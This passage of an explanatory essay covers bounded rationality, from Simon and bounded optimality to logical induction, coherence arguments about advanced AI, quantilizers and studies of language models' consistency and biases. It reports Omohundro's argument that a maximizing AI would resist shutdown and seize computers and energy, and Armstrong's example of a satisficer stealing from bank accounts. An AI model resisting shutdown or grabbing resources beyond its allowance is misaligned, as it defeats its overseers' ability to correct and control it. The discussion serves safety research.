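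Conlisk advised stopping at the second problem in practice, so that the effort of thinking is counted once. This gives usable models, but he accepted that something other than optimization then determines where the series stops. Other economists didn't look for an optimal amount of thought. Ariel Rubinstein proposed writing the steps of people's decision procedures explicitly into economic models. Thomas Sargent modelled people as statisticians who estimate how the economy works from past data and revise their estimates as new data arrive.

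### Judging the whole program

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to define a good program. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, pointed out that a chess program might be certain to find the right move and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Having the program work out how much to calculate before each move doesn't help, because that can be harder than choosing the move itself.

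They proposed to evaluate programs instead of single decisions. A machine is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

*l** = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all *l* in L_*M*

where *M* is the machine, L_*M* is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments it may meet, each with a probability. V(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the average utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in those environments, and "argmax" picks out the program for which this is highest. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain it.

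Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points. A slow program is right 95 percent of the time and takes 10 seconds, and a fast one is right 80 percent of the time and takes 1 second. If the score drops by *c* points each second, the slow program scores 95 − 10*c* on average and the fast one 80 − *c*, so the fast program is better when *c* is more than 15/9, or about 1.67. A third program runs the fast method and then the slow one, and gives the best answer it has when time runs out.

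| Conditions | Slow | Fast | Fast, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each second costs 1 point | 85 | 79 | 84 |
| Each second costs 2 points | 75 | 78 | 73 |
| Deadline after 5 seconds | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Deadline at a random moment within 20 seconds | 47.5 | 76 | 82.75 |

Russell and Subramanian proved that for simple machines of this kind, a single method is always enough when the deadline is known or when each unit of delay reduces the result's value by the same amount. When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of methods can do better, as in the last row. Their own example was a machine that reads addresses on letters and must route each letter before the next one arrives.

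This answers the regress because deciding how much to think is one of the things a program may do. A fourth program could spend half a second judging how hard the question is and then pick a method. It would get its own column in the table, and that half second would count against it like any other time it used. A best program must also exist, since a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify the best one for chess.

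Limits on computation can also change what kind of behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two players with unlimited reasoning who know they will play a hundred rounds will betray each other from the start, because nothing deters betrayal in the last round, so nothing deters it in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that if the players are simple machines with too little memory relative to the number of rounds, mostly cooperating can be stable.

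The regress passes from the agent to the designer, who has to find the program and decide how long to look for it. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considered choosers who know how a signal arises, as a regulator knows how a company runs a drug trial, but must work out what the signal implies. Assuming a standard conjecture about computing, Liu proved that no efficient program can find the best action for every such process and signal, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. Good efficient programs may still exist for particular environments, and a bounded-optimal designer looks for these.

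The fast program is the best one, yet it makes some mistakes that nine more seconds would have prevented. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the problem of rational irrationality. He proposes judging an act separately from the deliberation behind it, so that good deliberation can still lead to a bad answer.

### A bias as a saving of effort

Psychologists have applied the same idea to the biases that Kahneman and Tversky found. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a method for this, resource-rational analysis, in 2020. A researcher works out which mental procedure would give the highest expected utility, after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses, and compares people with that procedure.

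Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the number they started from. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and asked people what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

On Lieder and Griffiths's account, people start from a number and improve it in small steps, each of which takes time. The final estimate is still biased because they stop when another step would not be worth the time. To use invented figures, suppose the starting number is 80 too low, each step halves the remaining error, and a person loses one point for each unit of error. The first four steps then save 40, 20, 10 and 5 points. If each step takes 6 points' worth of time, it's best to stop after three, with the estimate still 10 too low. If each step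 takes 12 points' worth, it's best to stop after two, with the estimate 20 too low.

In two experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence about why people stop adjusting, but it doesn't explain why they would start from a number on a wheel, which carries no information about the United Nations.

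### Whether this is still Simon's idea

Gigerenzer objects that optimization under constraints abandons Simon's aim. To find the best moment to stop searching, a person must know what further search would probably find and how much time, effort or money it would take. That requires more knowledge and computing ability than the original problem, and Simon introduced satisficing because people lack both.

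The usual reply is that only the theorist has to optimize. A bounded-optimal program may be a fixed rule, such as satisficing or take-the-best, that the agent follows without calculating whether a better one exists. Simon wrote in 1976, in a line that Russell and Subramanian quote, that the overall aim is to find the decision with the lowest cost or highest return, "net of computational costs". He could therefore describe the problem as one of optimization, though he thought it was more useful to ask how people reach a decision at all.

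The reply works well for bounded optimality, where the theorist has to name a program the machine can run, but less well for rational inattention. Maćkowiak and colleagues say the manager acts "as if" choosing the best pattern of attention, and their formula contains no steps a manager could follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the popularity of such models partly to Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions, which Simon had rejected.

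The theorist also needs to know how much a person loses by thinking more. A theorist who chooses this figure after seeing what people did can make almost any behaviour appear optimal. The anchoring experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters set the penalties themselves and could have found that people ignored them.

### Do language models economize on reasoning?

Language models provide another test of resource-rational analysis, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token (word fragment) they write takes computing time. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (February 2026), Hu, Roshan and Varma examined whether models use this computation as the theory predicts, even though their training had not explicitly penalised them for using more of it.

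The task amounts to working out which two of several switches control a lamp. Each puzzle gives the model the positions of between 3 and 16 switches over a series of trials, and whether the lamp was on in each trial. It also states the rule, for example that both switches must be on. Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 puzzles under ten rules and gave them to two models from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

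A model can test one pair of switches at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross off every pair that each one rules out. The second method requires keeping track of many pairs at once, but it can be quick. With 16 switches, there are 120 possible pairs. If the lamp lights when half the switches are on, 28 pairs remain under the "both on" rule and 64 under the rule that exactly one of the two must be on (XOR).

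With few switches, the models mostly tested pair by pair, and with more switches they shifted toward crossing off. Under XOR and its opposite, the DeepSeek models made this shift less and the Qwen models hardly made it at all. The models' reasoning grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of switches and trials, and was longest under these two rules. Models trained to reason stayed almost perfectly accurate throughout, while ordinary models did worse on the XOR puzzles as the number of switches grew. When ordinary models had to answer without reasoning, they failed almost at once.

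Hu and colleagues call this compelling evidence that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving effort. The shift in strategy is more interesting, because it depended on the rule as well as the size of the puzzle. But the number of pairs and trials only loosely predicted which strategy a model used. The strategy labels also came from another language model, and they matched human labels on 86 percent of a test sample.

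The longer reasoning is weaker evidence, because any method that writes out its steps will write more for a bigger puzzle, whether or not the extra steps are worthwhile. A proper test would be to put a price on tokens, raise it, and see whether the models stop sooner, as people did in the anchoring experiments. Hu and colleagues themselves suggest that long reasoning may reflect a model's difficulty in keeping track of intermediate results.

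### Betting on a digit of π

The theories so far cover how much an agent should think, but not what it should believe about a calculation it hasn't finished. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this either. In Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π, someone who obeys the theory can't be unsure of the digit, even before calculating it.

Probability theory treats a reasoner as having already worked out all the logical consequences of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical truth, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. But a reasoner that doesn't yet know the digit can find it only by more thinking,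 not by observing the world as it would to learn how a coin landed.

Even everyday beliefs are too numerous to check for full consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites Christopher Cherniak's point that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check the approximately 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of 140 logically independent beliefs.

Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox. The statistician I. J. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but won't reveal it, since one can coherently be unsure what the accomplice knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the uncertainty is then about the accomplice's knowledge rather than the digit itself.

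Garrabrant and colleagues begin by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it's false. A slow process proves theorems one after another while traders buy and sell. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day spends a limited amount before the proof appears, then makes 50 cents a day forever.

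A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that simple logic hasn't ruled out using the theorems proved so far. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time needed to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Standard probability theory is stricter because it requires that nobody be able to construct a set of bets that the reasoner is sure to lose, while the new criterion rules out only exploitation by traders with limited computing time.

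Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable method can meet this criterion, and that several guarantees follow from it:

- Every price settles down in the end, at $1 for statements that can be proved and $0 for those that can be disproved. The final prices obey all the laws of probability.
- If an efficient program can list a series of true statements, the reasoner learns to believe each one by the day it appears on the list, however long its proof would take. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run. The reasoner comes to expect one of those three numbers well before each run finishes.
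- If no efficient method can predict the remote digits of π, the reasoner gives each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent, which is what Savage's bettor would want.

The method combines more and more traders into one large fund and sets prices at which the fund can make almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders may change their orders only gradually as prices change. For example, a statement might be true only if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would be stable. But a trader who has to move gradually from buying to selling as the price rises will neither buy nor sell at some price, and that price is stable.

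Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "ultimately impractical". The method uses computing time very inefficiently. Its guarantees apply in the long run, with poor bounds on how soon they take hold, so the prices may be absurd for any practical length of time. The method also doesn't select which computations to run, so it can eventually give Savage's bettor reasonable odds but can't determine whether computing the digit is worth the effort.

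*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it's too small to hold a complete model of that world and has to reason about itself as well. If it already knows that it will take a $10 bill and leave a $5 one, the usual formula for the value of taking the $5 divides zero by zero. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proved that failures critics had long attributed to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, occur in a variant of it.

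## Arguments about advanced AI and tests of language models, 2008–2026

Simon rejected expected-utility maximization as a description of people because they lack the information and computing power it requires. Some researchers who worry about AI expect the theory to fit machines that have far more of both. In *The basic AI drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would come to express their goals as utility functions and act roughly as maximizers. His talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot maximizes games won, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could no longer play, and a reason to seize computers and energy. Nearly any other goal would give it the same reasons, so it matters whether capable machines will be maximizers.

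### Paying to go in circles

The argument is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. The simplest case is circular preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic negotiating a job in 1955. Because of the prestige, the candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But the candidate also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige.

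The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. The candidate swaps the full professorship for the assistant post, swaps that for the associate post, and then swaps back to the full professorship, ending up with the original contract and $60 less. After 83 rounds the dean would have $4,980, almost a year's salary. Philosophers call this a money pump. It can't work on anyone who ranks the jobs by giving each one a number, because three numbers can't form a circle in which each is larger than the next.

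A candidate who knows about all three offers can avoid this pump. They can see that accepting the second offer leads to the third, and so to the original job at a cost of $60, so it's better to stop at the assistant post for $20. Gustafsson accepts this, but describes another pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean first offers to settle on the full professorship for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post for nothing, and after a second refusal the assistant post for nothing. The candidate knows that at the last step they would take the assistant post. At the second step they would therefore take the associate post, which they prefer to the assistant post. So the first choice is between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, and the candidate pays $20 for a job they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

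In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) extends the argument to risk with two choices adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference means that u($1 million) is more than 0.9 × u($5 million). The second means that 0.5 × u($1 million) is less than 0.45 × u($5 million), and doubling both sides gives u($1 million) less than 0.9 × u($5 million), which contradicts the first.

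To exploit this, someone sets a switch to the $1 million prize and announces a coin flip that will decide whether the person gets to play. Before the flip, the person has a 50 percent chance of $1 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lets them play, moving the switch back would make the $1 million certain, so they pay another penny to do that. They would have been better off leaving the switch alone, whichever way the coin landed.

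Competitors have an incentive to look for such weaknesses, but Omohundro noted that markets and natural selection act only against the ones somebody is already exploiting. A machine that can rewrite itself could search for all of them and would try to remove each one "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

### What consistency leaves open

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 post, Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches on the floor maximizes the function U(*h*, *a*) that equals 1 if *a* is what the robot would in fact do after the history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The robot scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximizes utility perfectly without being dangerous. Money-pump arguments have the same weakness, since someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays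 to fly home may have wanted the round trip.

Replying to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour is possible but argues that some kinds become more likely. In her example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. Some strange utility function favours this sequence. But if the assistant wants a good membership and more money for its user, then the assistant, its makers or its user will have a reason to correct it. After the correction, it will probably want much the same things and waste less.

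Grace concedes that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't made people consistent about Allais's gambles.

Shah is right about the mathematics. The argument that advanced AI is dangerous needs a further premise, that the machine has preferences about results in the world and not just about its own sequence of actions. Training that rewards results makes this premise more plausible, because a system that runs in circles scores badly, but no theorem guarantees it.

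AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the arguments apply only to something that has preferences and could thwart them by its own choices. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), think it is a mistake to see language models as on their way to becoming such agents. Drawing heavily on Simon, they compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganize relations among people. In their account, language models reorganize relations between users and the people who wrote the training text.

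### Preferences with gaps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also assumes that an agent can compare any two options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that money pumps don't show that an advanced AI would meet this condition.

Someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still can't choose, their preferences have a gap, and no numbers can represent those preferences, because the egg and the egg plus a dollar would both need the same number as the album.

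Such a person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. They can prevent this by following a simple rule of never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second swap, which doesn't go against their preferences because they don't prefer the egg to the album. If an agent can foresee the trades on offer, the rule never makes it act against a preference, so it can avoid exploitation without maximizing any utility function. Thornley hoped to use such gaps in preferences to build AI systems that let people switch them off, since a system with no preference between a short run and a long one has no reason to give anything up for the long one.

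Wentworth and Lorell reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to close them. In their example, two people, John and David, share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. John would therefore veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

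Before any offers arrive, they could agree that John will sometimes allow the first change and David the second. If they choose the odds so that anchovy turns up as often as before, the only effect is less mushroom and more pepperoni. Pepperoni is worth one point more than mushroom to each of them, so moving 10 percent of outcomes from mushroom to pepperoni gains each 0.1 points on average. A single agent with gaps in its preferences could get the same benefit by rewriting them.

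The bargain requires John and David to expect the same offers, and to think about the future when they make the agreement but not when they accept a pizza. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge both weaknesses and suggest fixes. Thornley's rule has a similar problem, because real agents seldom know what someone will offer them next. Both arguments concern what an agent would have reason to do, which may differ from what training leads it to do.

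### The cost of finding inconsistencies

An agent has to find its inconsistencies before it can remove them. If a plan has 20 steps with ten possible actions at each, there are 10²⁰ plans and about 5 × 10³⁹ pairs of plans to compare. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he argues that if a machine much smarter than people goes in circles because it can't work out how to avoid it, people won't spot the circle either, so the machine will look coherent to them.

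This reply defends only a weaker form of the prediction. As with the logical induction criterion, the machine will be safe only from exploiters of limited ability, in this case people. Other machines may still find flaws. A bounded-optimal program may well keep a flaw that wastes a cent a year if removing it takes a dollar's worth of computing. Gigerenzer points out that Savage thought the theory applied only in "small worlds", where the chooser knows every possible state and consequence.

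People are inconsistent too, but in their 2016 review, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found no evidence that anyone had become an actual money pump, despite more than 100 studies of intransitive, or circular, choice. This weakens the claim that such preferences ruin people, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A person who is offered the first contract again can simply stop, and few swindlers bother to map someone's preferences. A software agent might handle thousands of offers an hour from other software that probes it for weaknesses, and every copy of the agent would have the same ones. If AI systems also rarely lose anything this way, they are safer from exploitation, but there is also less pressure on them to become maximizers.

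### Aiming lower on purpose

If maximizers are dangerous, an obvious alternative is to use Simon's satisficing and build AI systems that accept an outcome that is good enough. But the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer may behave just like a maximizer.

Suppose an AI system has to raise at least $1,000 for a charity. A cake sale would bring in $1,100, and emptying other people's bank accounts would bring in $10 million. Both plans meet the standard, so a satisficer takes whichever it finds first, and a program might find the theft first. Armstrong's own example of a satisfactory plan was to become a maximizer, since a maximizer would almost certainly reach the target.

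Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take in the same position. It ranks these actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction *q* of the total probability. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Let P(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and Q(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the machine keeps had a total probability of *q* and now have a total of 1, so each becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before. (If an action straddles the cutoff, the machine keeps only part of its probability.) All the others drop to zero. So Q(*a*) is never more than P(*a*)/*q*, and for any harm *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

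Σ Q(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ P(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

With *q* at 0.01, an expected harm of one in a million rises to at most one in 10,000, reaching that limit only if all the harmful actions rank in the top 1 percent. If a harmful action ranks first, a maximizer chooses it every time.

In an invented example, the trusted distribution spreads its plans evenly in value from 0 to 100.

| Fraction *q* | Average value of the chosen plan | Expected harm, at most |
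|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trusted distribution) | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99.995 | 1 in 100 |

The example favors the quantilizer because no plan is much better than the rest. Suppose one plan in a million is a breakthrough worth 1,000. A maximizer chooses it, but a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 chooses it only once in 10,000 tries, and the average value of its choices is still below 100. The quantilizer will seldom find a plan that people would almost never think of, which is also why it is safer.

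The method is attractive because its designers don't have to specify the harm in advance. But they need a trusted distribution whose expected harm is tiny, and a way to sample from it accurately. Actions that are safe when a person takes them must also be safe when the machine takes them. The bound covers only one choice. If each of 10,000 independent choices carries a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent, compared with 1 percent under the trusted distribution.

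Operators can also cap the computing time and spending of today's AI agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway resource use among the agents' recurring failures. He notes that operating systems limit a program's resources without measuring the value of letting it continue, and wants agents to have explicit budgets. A budget limits how long an agent can search, but the agent may find an extreme plan early in the search.

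### Are language models becoming more consistent?

Two groups have tested this and seem to disagree. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and

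P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal curve, gives 50 percent when the two averages are equal and approaches 100 percent as *x* pulls ahead.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, with under 1 percent in the largest, and their valuations of gambles were closer to expected utility. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that the value of a human life depends on the person's nationality.

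Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into bias and variance. They defined incoherence as

variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues scored language models on how random their errors were, from 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake to 1 for one whose errors are purely random. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the random share of their errors became. Larger models had a smaller random share on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their share was often no smaller, or was larger. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

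That conclusion relies heavily on a ratio, the share of total error due to variance, which can rise even when both bias and variance fall. Suppose a better model cuts its squared bias from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Its total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and its behaviour becomes less random, but its incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 percent.

The two groups also measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether choices among many outcomes fit one ranking, while Hägele and colleagues tested whether repeated attempts at one task go wrong in the same way. A job candidate who follows the dean's circle the same way every time has no variance and so shows no incoherence by the second measure, although no utility function over the three jobs fits the choices. Conversely, someone can have a consistent ranking but act on it erratically. A model's preferences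 can therefore become more orderly while it still fails unpredictably on long tasks. Answers to hypothetical questions are also weak evidence of what a model will pursue when it works for hours as an agent.

### Where models' biases come from

Early studies tested language models with the kinds of questions psychologists had given people. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023) found that GPT-3 made the mistake people usually make on the Linda problem. It did as well as people or better on many other tasks, but small changes to a question could cause large errors. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) used puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. As OpenAI's models grew, they at first gave more of the tempting wrong answers that people give. The ChatGPT models then mostly avoided these answers, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out their reasoning.

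*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was a broader test, covering six fields from psychology to game theory, with models that included GPT-4o and Llama 2. Larger models generally scored as more rational, and models did better on concrete situations than on abstract ones. But the scores are hard to interpret. Some come from questionnaires about traits such as enjoyment of thinking, where a model's answers can only reflect what it has learned to say. The benchmark also counts betraying a partner as rational in some games and cooperating as rational in others. Game theory can justify both, but combining them into one level of rationality makes little sense. The tested models are also now far behind the best, so their error rates are mostly of historical interest.

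The causes of the errors may last longer. One is the human text that models learn to predict in pretraining, the first stage of their training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data that different pretrained models received in later training. The models' patterns of bias mostly followed the original pretraining. This fits the idea that models absorb people's mistakes along with their language, although pretraining runs differ in other ways too. Models also make mistakes of their own. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi (2024) found that models' wrong answers to such problems often didn't match the typical human error, and that models answered the same question differently when asked again.

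Models can also learn correct answers from human text. The Linda problem has been in print since the 1980s, usually alongside its solution. Bowen Jiang and colleagues (2024) built new versions of it and found that models' success on the classic problems depended largely on superficial patterns in the wording.

Other errors come from too little computation, as when ordinary models had to solve Hu and colleagues' switch puzzles without reasoning. These errors should become rarer when a model can take more steps to reason. Simon's theory is about this kind of error, since the model may have learned everything it needs and still be unable to work out the answer in the steps available.

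A researcher could use the taxi problem to tell these causes apart. If a model gives 80 percent when it must answer immediately and 41 percent after working through the numbers, it had too little computation the first time. If it still gives 80 percent after plenty of reasoning, it may have learned the human mistake. The researcher can then raise the witness's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, which changes the correct answer to about 61 percent. A model that still gives 41 percent has memorized the published answer.
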